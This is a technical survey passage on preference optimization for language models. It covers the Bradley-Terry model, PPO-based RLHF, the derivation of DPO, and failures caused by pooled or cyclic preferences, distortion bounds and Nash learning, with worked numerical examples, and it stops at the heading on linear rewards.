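# The learning theory of preference optimization: what has been proved about DPO, reward models and PPO, and what it changed in practice

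## What is preference optimization, and how is DPO derived?

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons, in which a person or another model has judged which of two responses to the same prompt is better. It comes after pretraining on large amounts of text, which produces a model that continues text, and supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, which teaches the model to respond to requests. Preference optimization then makes the kind of response that people choose more likely and the kind they reject less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the combined effect of the stages after pretraining with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B gives the name and then continues with unrelated scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, names George W. Bush,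 adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

Two methods have dominated this stage. The older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a model that scores responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The newer one, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), comes from a May 2023 Stanford paper of the same name by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues. DPO has the same mathematical objective as RLHF but needs only one supervised loss.

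### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Each entry in a comparison dataset holds a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (for "winner") and a rejected response y_l (for "loser"). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's judgements on several language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer, and the entry records that choice but not how much better the answer was.

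To train InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairs, since four ranked responses contain six comparisons and nine contain 36. The dataset covered 33,000 prompts. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so a comparison is better treated as a noisy observation than as a fact about the two responses.

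The usual model of that noise goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry. It gives every response a numerical score r(x,y), the reward, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

P(y beats y' | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

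### Two-stage RLHF and the cost of PPO

A language model produces a response one token, or word fragment, at a time. The probability it assigns to the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is called a policy and written π(y|x), where x is the prompt and y is the response. The reference model π_ref is the policy before preference training, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning.

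The first stage of RLHF fits a reward model. Engineers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the dataset. This is maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model, so the fitted scores are those that make the recorded choices most probable.

In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. The aim is to maximize

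E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts and over responses that π itself generates. The KL divergence is the average, again over responses from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty has a practical purpose. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, it holds the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

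Gradient descent cannot optimize this objective directly, because the policy generates text by sampling discrete tokens, and the score is not a differentiable function of those samples. Reinforcement learning works around this by trial and error, and the standard algorithm for language models has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, called the critic or value model, predicts the final score from an unfinished response. The advantage A is the difference between the outcome and this prediction. It indicates whether a token turned out better or worse than expected, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely.

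PPO's contribution is a limit on the size of each update. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) proposed maximizing the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A, where "clip" keeps ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with positive A by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further. The policy therefore changes in small steps, and each new round needs new responses.

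PPO takes a lot of memory. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) counts at least four models in use during training: the policy being trained, the frozen reference model, the frozen reward model and the critic. The critic can be as large as the policy, and because it is also being trained, it needs its own gradients and optimizer state. *Efficient RLHF* left out full fine-tuning with PPO because of its "extreme cost".

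Generation also takes time that extra hardware does little to reduce, because each token has to wait for the one before it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this sequential generation as the dominant bottleneck of PPO and finds PPO the most resource-intensive of the online methods it compares. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and each update used 1,024 new responses of up to 5,120 tokens each. Their baseline took its rewards from an automatic answer checker instead of a learned reward model, but its PPO loop was otherwise standard.

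### From the objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the observation that the second-stage objective has an exact solution on paper. Take one prompt x and let π range over all probability distributions on responses. Both terms of the objective are averages over responses from π, so they combine into the average of r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Maximizing this is the same as minimizing it after division by −β, which gives the average of

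log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β = log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β))].

The right-hand side would be the integrand of a KL divergence if its denominator were a probability distribution. It is not one, since it need not sum to 1, but dividing by its own sum repairs that. Define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β),

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Only the first term depends on π. By Gibbs' inequality, it is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. This optimal policy is the reference model with the probability of each response reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. A small β makes the reweighting drastic, and a large β leaves the reference model almost unchanged.

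Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work. On its own it is of little use for training, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of a hundred tokens. Their step was to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The intractable Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of a preference depends on the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt, and in that difference β log Z(x) occurs once with a plus and once with a minus:

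P(y beats y' | x) = σ( β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)) ).

This equation links the observable choices to the optimal policy with no reward model in between. What remains is maximum likelihood. Put the trainable policy π_θ, with network weights θ, in the place of π*, and choose the weights that make the recorded comparisons most probable. The DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

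−log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss from the first stage with the reward replaced by β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). This expression is the implicit reward, which is why the Stanford paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

For each comparison, a gradient update raises the log-probability of the preferred response y_w relative to that of the rejected response y_l, with a weight of β·σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. The σ factor is close to 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the preferred one, and close to 0 when it has a much lower one. At the start of training π_θ equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero, every σ factor is one half, and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69.

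Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities. They also produce the same optimal policy, because the extra amount cancels against Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues prove that if β > 0 and π_ref gives every response a positive probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and the π in it is the optimal policy for the whole class. The change of variables therefore loses no generality as long as π may be any distribution.

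### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and 2, and β = 1.

| Response | π_ref | r | π_ref·exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.43 | −0.143 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.10 | −1.143 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.47 | 0.857 |

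The fourth column sums to Z = 3.137, and dividing by it gives π*. Response C has the highest reward and more than doubles its share, but A keeps 43% because its probability under the reference model was so high. A policy that always answered C would score only 0.39 on the objective, a reward of 2 minus a KL penalty of log 5, about 1.61. The reference model scores 0.90, and π* scores log Z, about 1.14. With β = 0.5 the optimum would be roughly (0.25, 0.02, 0.73), and with β = 5 it would be about (0.51, 0.25, 0.25), close to the reference model.

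Each log-ratio in the last column equals the reward minus log Z, which is 1.143 here. Because this constant is the same for every response, we can recover the differences between rewards from the policy, but not the rewards themselves. C's reward exceeds A's by 0.857 + 0.143 = 1, A's exceeds B's by −0.143 + 1.143 = 1, and C's exceeds B's by 2.

DPO uses this without being given the rewards. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, people choose C over A in 73% of comparisons, A over B in 73% and C over B in 88%. The expected logistic loss is smallest when the predicted difference equals the log-odds of the true preference, a standard fact that *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates for comparisons. Here the log-odds are 1, 1 and 2. A policy whose implicit rewards differ by these amounts must be proportional to π_ref·exp(r), and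 since its probabilities sum to 1, it must be (0.43, 0.10, 0.47). So with unlimited comparisons of all three pairs, one supervised fit gives the policy that RLHF is designed to find in two stages.

### Why university groups took it up

DPO removes most of what makes PPO computationally demanding. It needs no separate stage for training a reward model, no value model, and no generation of responses during training (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*). Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory either, because its log-probabilities for the whole dataset can be computed beforehand. This halves peak memory compared with running the reference model alongside the model being trained. The core of the DPO loss takes four lines of code.

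Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters. When writing positive film reviews, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO.

DPO's timing helped its adoption. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that in the spring of 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source tools, and most openly available "aligned" models had had only supervised fine-tuning. Researchers took until about the autumn to find suitable data and settings for DPO, including surprisingly low learning rates. Then Zephyr-β and Tülu 2, two open models trained with DPO, prompted a lot of similar work, and Meta later used the method for Llama 3 Instruct.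 University labs that could not afford a PPO pipeline could now run their own preference experiments.

DPO probably also appealed to theorists because they could analyze it with existing statistical tools. In PPO, several networks change or interact and the data depend on the current policy, whereas DPO minimizes a logistic loss on a fixed dataset. Wills and colleagues treat DPO as a binary prediction problem, where the task is to predict which of two responses to a prompt wins. Statisticians have studied such problems for decades.

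### The premises of the derivation

The algebra above is exact, so DPO can fail to reach its target policy only if one of the following premises is false or the optimizer stops short of the minimum.

1. Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. The derivation substitutes the implicit reward into that model, and the cancellation of Z(x) depends on preferences being a function of a reward difference.
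2. The comparisons determine the reward well enough. They can fix it only up to an amount that depends on the prompt, and whatever else they leave open must not matter for π*.
3. The dataset is large enough. The equation for π* concerns the probability that one response beats another, whereas a dataset contains a limited number of wins and losses, often a single label for a pair.
4. The dataset covers the relevant responses. The loss involves only the responses that occur in the data, while π* assigns a probability to every response the model could give.
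5. The network can express π*. The minimization that produced π* ranged over all probability distributions, but training ranges only over those that some setting of the weights θ can produce.

Each premise can fail independently. For instance, even a network of unlimited size will have some error if no single score can represent the preferences. Wills and colleagues therefore bound the error from a failure of Bradley-Terry separately from the errors due to limited capacity and finite data.

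## Do human comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model?

DPO's derivation first assumes, as two-stage RLHF does, that comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. This assumption amounts to a condition on the preference probabilities that we can state without scores.

Fix a prompt, and let f(y,y') be the log-odds that y beats y', that is, log(p/(1 − p)) where p is the probability that y wins. Under Bradley-Terry f(y,y') = r(y) − r(y'), so for any three responses

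f(A,B) + f(B,C) + f(C,A) = 0,

because each score occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The converse also holds, and Wills and colleagues give a short proof. Pick any response y₀ and define r(y) = f(y,y₀). If the log-odds sum to zero around the triangle y, y', y₀, then f(y,y') = f(y,y₀) − f(y',y₀) = r(y) − r(y'). So preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses.

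A cycle breaks this condition because all three terms are positive when A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. But preferences with a consistent order can break it too. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.7. Under Bradley-Terry, odds of 7 to 3 in the first two comparisons imply odds of 49 to 9 for A against C, which is a probability of 0.845, not 0.7. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that transitivity is enough only for a much weaker kind of score, one that shows which response usually wins but not how often.

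If people compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts adjacent scores 0.58 apart and predicts 64%, 64% and 76% instead of 70% each time. The fitted order is correct, but more data won't fix the errors in the predicted percentages.

### Structure, capacity and sample size

Wills and colleagues measure the violation with what they call triangle-curl. They take the sum of the log-odds around a triangle, square it, and average over prompts and over random triples of responses. The result is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. They then bound DPO's excess loss, meaning the amount by which its logistic loss exceeds that of the true preference probabilities:

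excess loss ≤ capacity term + triangle-curl/24 + sample-size term.

The capacity term reflects how closely the network can approximate the best available score. If that score is reasonably smooth, the term goes to zero as the network gets wider and deeper. The sample-size term shrinks with more comparisons, though a larger network can increase it. Triangle-curl depends only on people's preferences, so a larger network reduces the capacity error but not the structural error.

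In the example with three probabilities of 0.7, the sum around the triangle is 0.85. If both responses in a comparison come independently and uniformly from the three, the triangle-curl is 0.16 and the bound on the structural error is 0.0067. The actual excess loss of the best fit is 0.0056, so the bound is fairly tight here.

Under the extra assumption that all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. With δ = 0.1, this lower bound is 25 times smaller than the upper bound, so a positive triangle-curl guarantees some excess loss but leaves its size quite uncertain. A higher loss need not mean worse decisions. Wills and colleagues show that an excess loss of ε lowers accuracy at predicting the winner by at most √(2ε). In the example, this bound allows a drop of 10.6 percentage points, but the actual drop is zero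 because the fitted scores have the right order.

### When a dataset fits the model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, approach the condition from the way a dataset comes about. Suppose a developer draws the preferred response from one distribution, p₊(y|x), and independently draws the rejected response from another, p₋(y|x). The entries in which y wins against y' then have probability proportional to p₊(y|x)·p₋(y'|x), and those in which y' wins have probability proportional to p₊(y'|x)·p₋(y|x). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of y beating y', and the logarithm of these odds is a difference of scores, with

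r(x,y) = log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)).

So Bradley-Terry holds exactly. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that whenever preference probabilities follow Bradley-Terry, some pair of independent distributions produces the same probabilities.

A developer can create this independence, for example by having a strong model write every preferred response and a weak model every rejected one. The score then measures which model a response resembles, which is useful only if the models differ in the way people care about. Independence is doubtful when someone creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking with conditional-independence tests, but they expect such tests to be difficult for high-dimensional data like text.

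When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, training with the usual loss finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to them. The loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. Comparing different pairs can therefore change which model is closest, even with unlimited comparisons. In a synthetic test that broke the Bradley-Terry assumption, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The error in the scores, measured against the best-fitting ones, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, but the average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. On comparisons that did follow the model, the probability error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

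### What real comparisons show

Preference datasets are poorly suited to counting cycles directly. Detecting a cycle requires people to compare the same three responses with each other, preferably many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that each response in a typical alignment dataset appears in only one comparison. When annotators rank several responses, as InstructGPT's contractors did, the ranking prevents any one annotator's comparisons from forming a cycle. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from data to future work.

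A table of win rates in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) allows a rough test, though it was published for a different purpose. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged fourteen versions of a summarization model against each other. The version trained with RLHF beat one trained only to outdo the starting model in 85.2% of comparisons, and that one beat the starting model in 94.3%. Given these two figures, Bradley-Terry predicts that the RLHF version beats the starting model in 99.0% of comparisons, which matches the measured rate. The table also contains a cycle. The RLHF version beat a self-play version (51.1%), which beat a version averaged over its own past (51.2%), which beat the RLHF version (51.0%). These rates are so close to 50% that the cycle could easily be noise. More importantly, all the win rates are averages over many prompts with a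 single AI judge, so they don't rule out large violations of Bradley-Terry among individual responses or between people.

### Pooling people who disagree

Even if every individual follows Bradley-Terry, a population may not. Suppose three equally large groups each give their first choice a score of 4, their second 2 and their third 0. One group ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. In the pooled data, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 59% of comparisons. This cycle is an example of the Condorcet paradox, which Condorcet described for majority votes in the eighteenth century. Three labellers are enough to produce one, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* proves that cycles become almost certain in large problems if preferences are random. Real annotators, however, agree far more than random ones would.

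Pooling annotators' comparisons can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when preferences form no cycle and no annotators have opposing preferences. Suppose half the annotators follow the model with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for responses A, B and C, and the other half have no preference and choose at random. In the pooled data, A beats B and B beats C, each 69% of the time. Bradley-Terry then predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, but the actual rate is 74%, because the random choices keep every pooled rate below 75%.

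*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted scores then rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that uses each response's average probability of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a model that can give each response any score. The result holds because, at the minimum of the logistic loss, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A response's predicted wins rise with its own score, so the response with more wins has the higher score.

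An example with two groups shows how this departs from majority rule. Suppose 60% of people rank A above B above C, the other 40% rank B above C above A, and everyone chooses according to their ranking.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

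A majority prefers A to each alternative, but the fitted model gives B the highest score because B beats C every time. The model predicts that A loses to B in 58% of comparisons, although A wins 60% of them. Without C in the data, the fit would put A first, even though one could defend B as a compromise that nobody ranks last.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If this group is 80% of users and loses 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the others gain 10, then mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 units but loses 80% of the comparisons. The fitted model does rank responses by average utility, under mild conditions,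 if people's individual departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. This doesn't hold in general, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found the effect in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on the combination, then tested them on pairs of a safe and a harmful response to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The model trained on harmlessness preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of cases, the one trained on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the combined one in 25.1%. To reduce the combined model's rate, they had it predict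 a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number, and judged responses by the low end of that distribution. The better of two versions lowered the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. A policy trained with these scores can avoid responses on which the annotators' criteria conflict, but the method doesn't settle which criterion should take priority.

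### How much average satisfaction can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can be for the average user. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, preferring y to y' with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y'))), where k measures how sharply choices respond to utility. With k = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of cases. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over populations, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

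Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee less than

(k/2)·(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)),

which is about 2.5 for k = 5. The proof uses a small minority that values one response at 1 and all others at 0, and a large majority that values that response at 0 and the others at some tiny amount. The curve σ flattens out, so a strong preference adds much less to a win rate than its strength would justify. With the right group sizes the many weak preferences offset the few strong ones, and every pair splits 50-50. The data then contain no trace of which response the minority loves, even though it has the highest average utility by a factor that approaches the bound.

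RLHF can do worse than this. Without a limit on the policy's distance from the reference model, its distortion lies between roughly k (for large k) and the square of the bound above, which is about 6.4 at k = 5. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in k. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because the analysis lets the policy be any distribution, and the two methods then have the same optimum.

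The exponential case needs three responses, a, b and c. The majority values c at 1, a at 1/k and b at 0, while a tiny minority values only b. Nearly all comparisons involve c. Both a and b almost always lose to it, but the minority's votes can give b slightly more wins than a. With k = 5, a minority of 2.5% is enough: b beats c in 3.1% of comparisons and a beats c in 3.0%. So b gets the higher score, although its average utility is about an eighth of a's. With k = 10, a minority of 0.016% is enough, and a's average utility is then more than 600 times b's. This does harm only when the reference model almost never produces c, because the KL limit then leaves the policy to choose between a and b.

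Gölz and colleagues point out that this construction needs comparisons drawn from a distribution very different from the reference model's. If annotators compare samples from the reference model itself, as is common, the only known lower bound is the milder one of order k. It is an open question whether RLHF can do much worse in that case. All of these bounds are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility an actual population loses.

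### Finer representations expose more disagreement

A reward model converts a prompt and response into a vector, called the embedding, and computes a score from it, so two responses with the same vector get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the excess loss exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from giving the same vector to responses that people distinguish. The agreement cost is the distance between the preferences still visible in the vectors and those the fitted score predicts. The same split applies to DPO.

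A pure cycle shows how embedding loss and agreement cost trade off. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If the embedding merges A and C, their preferences against B average out to 50%. A constant score then fits perfectly, so all of the excess loss, 0.057 per pair, is embedding loss. If the embedding separates all three responses, there is no embedding loss. But the log-odds around the cycle sum to 3 log 2, whereas those from any score must sum to zero. The best score therefore still predicts 50% for every pair, and the same 0.057 is now agreement cost.

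Dong and colleagues found that embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as they added embedding dimensions, using joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. This is further evidence that real pooled preferences depart from Bradley-Terry, although it doesn't show how much of the departure consists of cycles. The sum of the two terms was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, so they conclude that a richer representation can be worse. The exact split alone doesn't support that conclusion, because if the finer embedding retains everything in the coarser one, every earlier score is still available and the best achievable loss cannot rise. The intermediate minimum presumably comes from imperfect fitting or limited data. That is consistent with the bounds of Wills and colleagues, in which extra capacity stops helping once only the structural error is left.

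### Is a correct ordering enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that the exact probabilities don't matter, because the purpose of a reward model is to identify the better response, and any increasing transformation of the true reward will do that. They call this property order consistency. One can aim for it by fitting a Bradley-Terry model or by training an ordinary binary classifier, and they compared the two in more than 12,000 training runs with six base models.

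The argument holds up well when the assumed noise is wrong. Sun and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry follows if each annotator perceives the true reward plus a personal error, and the difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution. A Gaussian difference would change the probabilities but not the order of the responses. The example with three probabilities of 0.7 also leaves the order intact.

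But the derivation also assumes that each response has one true reward, and that annotators differ only by error. When preferences form a cycle, no correct order exists. The example with the 60% and 40% groups has a majority order, but the fitted scores get its top two places wrong.

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy also depends on the size of the reward differences, not just the order of the rewards. Doubling all rewards preserves their order but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, which in the earlier example with three responses raised the best response's share from 47% to 73%. Adjusting β easily corrects a uniform doubling, but not a transformation that stretches some differences and compresses others. Order consistency is therefore enough when the reward model only has to pick the best of several samples, but not for PPO or DPO.

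### Policies that no other policy beats

A more radical reply is to give up the score. In Nash learning from human feedback, Munos and colleagues train a preference model that reads two responses together and outputs the probability that the first one wins. Such a model can represent cycles. With enough capacity and data, it also learns the same probabilities whichever pairs people happened to compare, so it avoids the dependence on sampling that Gölz and colleagues exploit. The goal is then the policy π that maximizes its win rate against its strongest opponent:

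max over π, min over π', of P(π beats π').

This describes a game between two players with the same options, and the solution is its Nash equilibrium. Any policy wins half the time against itself, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. When A, B and C form a symmetric cycle, the equilibrium policy chooses each a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

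Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is more stable than a policy that maximizes reward. In their example, three types of people form such a cycle, and one type is slightly rarer than the others. The reward-maximizing policy always gives the same answer, but switches to a different one if the rarer type becomes slightly more common. The equilibrium policy mixes answers, and its proportions change only a little. The example overstates the difference because it uses RLHF without a KL penalty. When the scores are nearly equal, a penalty keeps the RLHF policy close to the reference model and prevents the sudden switch.

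Nash learning's guarantee on average utility is more robust. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most about k/2, the unavoidable amount, for any population, choice of pairs or limit on distance from the reference model. This holds because the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Since σ is close enough to a straight line, that win rate limits how far the equilibrium policy's average utility can fall below the highest.

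Still, an equilibrium depends on which answers people prefer, not on how strongly they prefer them. In the Pell Grant example, answers that omit the grant beat those that mention it in 80% of comparisons, so without a KL penalty the equilibrium never mentions it. With the 60% and 40% groups, the equilibrium always answers A, the majority's favourite and everyone else's last choice, whereas the Borda count chose the compromise. Nash learning protects better against the worst outcomes, but it doesn't generally serve minorities better.

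The Nash equilibrium is also harder to compute. With a KL penalty for both players, the equilibrium is unique, and Munos and colleagues give an algorithm, Nash-MD, that converges to it. In each step, the current policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference model, and responses that win more often become more likely. If the algorithm can adjust the probability of every response separately, the KL divergence from the equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β = 0.1, this bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. On summaries, the best version of Nash-MD beat the RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons, but Munos and colleagues caution against treating this as a fair comparison because the two methods used different learned models of preference.

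Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) simplify the computation in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by having one policy play against itself, which is possible because both players have the same options. Their method, self-play preference optimization, samples several outputs from the current policy, compares them, and uses each output's win rate as its reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. They prove that the average of the successive policies approaches the equilibrium, and does so faster when one policy clearly beats all others. They also construct preferences for which neither RLHF nor DPO reaches the equilibrium.

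Swamy and colleagues ran their experiments on small decision problems and simulated robots, not language models. When three groups' preferences formed a cycle, self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly, whereas a policy trained with a reward model typically settled on a single option. When the preference labels contained random errors, self-play matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. The researchers attribute this to the fitted reward model averaging over labels, which smooths out individual mistakes.

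A reward model can score a single response from a language model, but self-play needs at least two responses to each prompt before it can score any. Self-play therefore brings back the generation during training that DPO had removed. The preference model can also be learned from a fixed dataset, but showing that no other policy beats the learned one requires data that is informative about those other policies too. Bradley-Terry requires much less, and the 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues still bases its account of reward learning on it, while describing the feedback as noisy, subjective and different between annotators.

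## How much do comparisons reveal about the underlying reward?

Suppose Bradley-Terry holds exactly and a developer can collect unlimited comparisons. The developer then knows the win rate for every compared pair, and the log-odds of each win rate equal the difference between the two rewards. The comparisons determine only these differences, so any two reward functions that agree on them fit the data equally well.

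### A constant for each prompt

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had rewards (1, 0, 2). The rewards (6, 5, 7) have the same differences, so they predict the same data. The zero level is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that one should judge a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs and its effect on behaviour, not read its raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Some developers set the zero level by shifting the scores to average zero on every prompt. DPO sets it differently, because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1, which makes the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference model equal 1.

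As the derivation of DPO showed, the constant does not affect the best policy for a single prompt. It also does not affect how policies rank by average reward on a fixed set of prompts, because it shifts every policy's average by the same amount.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't show whether the responses to one prompt are better than the responses to another. If one prompt has three equally excellent responses and another has three equally useless ones, people split 50-50 on every pair, and DPO gives all six responses an implicit reward of zero. A developer can't use these scores to find the prompts on which the model does badly, or to make it decline when its best answer falls below some standard.

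The constants also matter when rewards from several turns are added together and the policy influences which prompts come next. Suppose a chatbot can answer at once for a reward of 2, or ask a clarifying question for a reward of 1 and then give an answer worth 1.5. Asking is better, with a total of 2.5. But turn-by-turn comparisons don't determine the overall level of the second turn's rewards. If the fitted model sets them one point lower, the total drops to 1.5 and the policy learns not to ask. Comparing whole conversations avoids this error.

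### Which responses are linked

Within one prompt, all the reward differences can be recovered only if people's comparisons link every response to every other, directly or through other responses, a condition from the classical theory of paired comparisons. The rewards are then identifiable up to one constant, because differences along a chain of comparisons add up. If the responses fall into separate groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own free constant, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes in a proof about preference strength.

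For example, suppose responses A and B come from one model, C and D come from another, and annotators compare only responses from the same model. A beats B in 73% of comparisons, and C beats D in 73%. Rewards of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 4, 3) for A, B, C and D both fit these results perfectly. If the reference model gives all four responses equal probability and β = 1, the optimal policy produces C or D 50% of the time under the first set of rewards and 95% under the second. Comparing A with C would show which set is right, but further comparisons within the original pairs would not.

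Training still produces an answer, but that answer depends on the starting point as well as the data. If DPO can adjust each response's log-probability separately before normalization, every step raises one member of a pair and lowers the other by the same amount. Training that starts from the reference model therefore ends at the policy for (1, 0, 1, 0).

In real preference datasets, the graph of comparisons is far from connected. Sun and colleagues contrast these datasets with public leaderboards, where people compare whole chatbots. One leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or about 26,000 per model. When each response appears in only one comparison, the graph consists entirely of isolated pairs. The assumption that similar responses have similar rewards puts those pairs on a common scale.

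### Linear rewards

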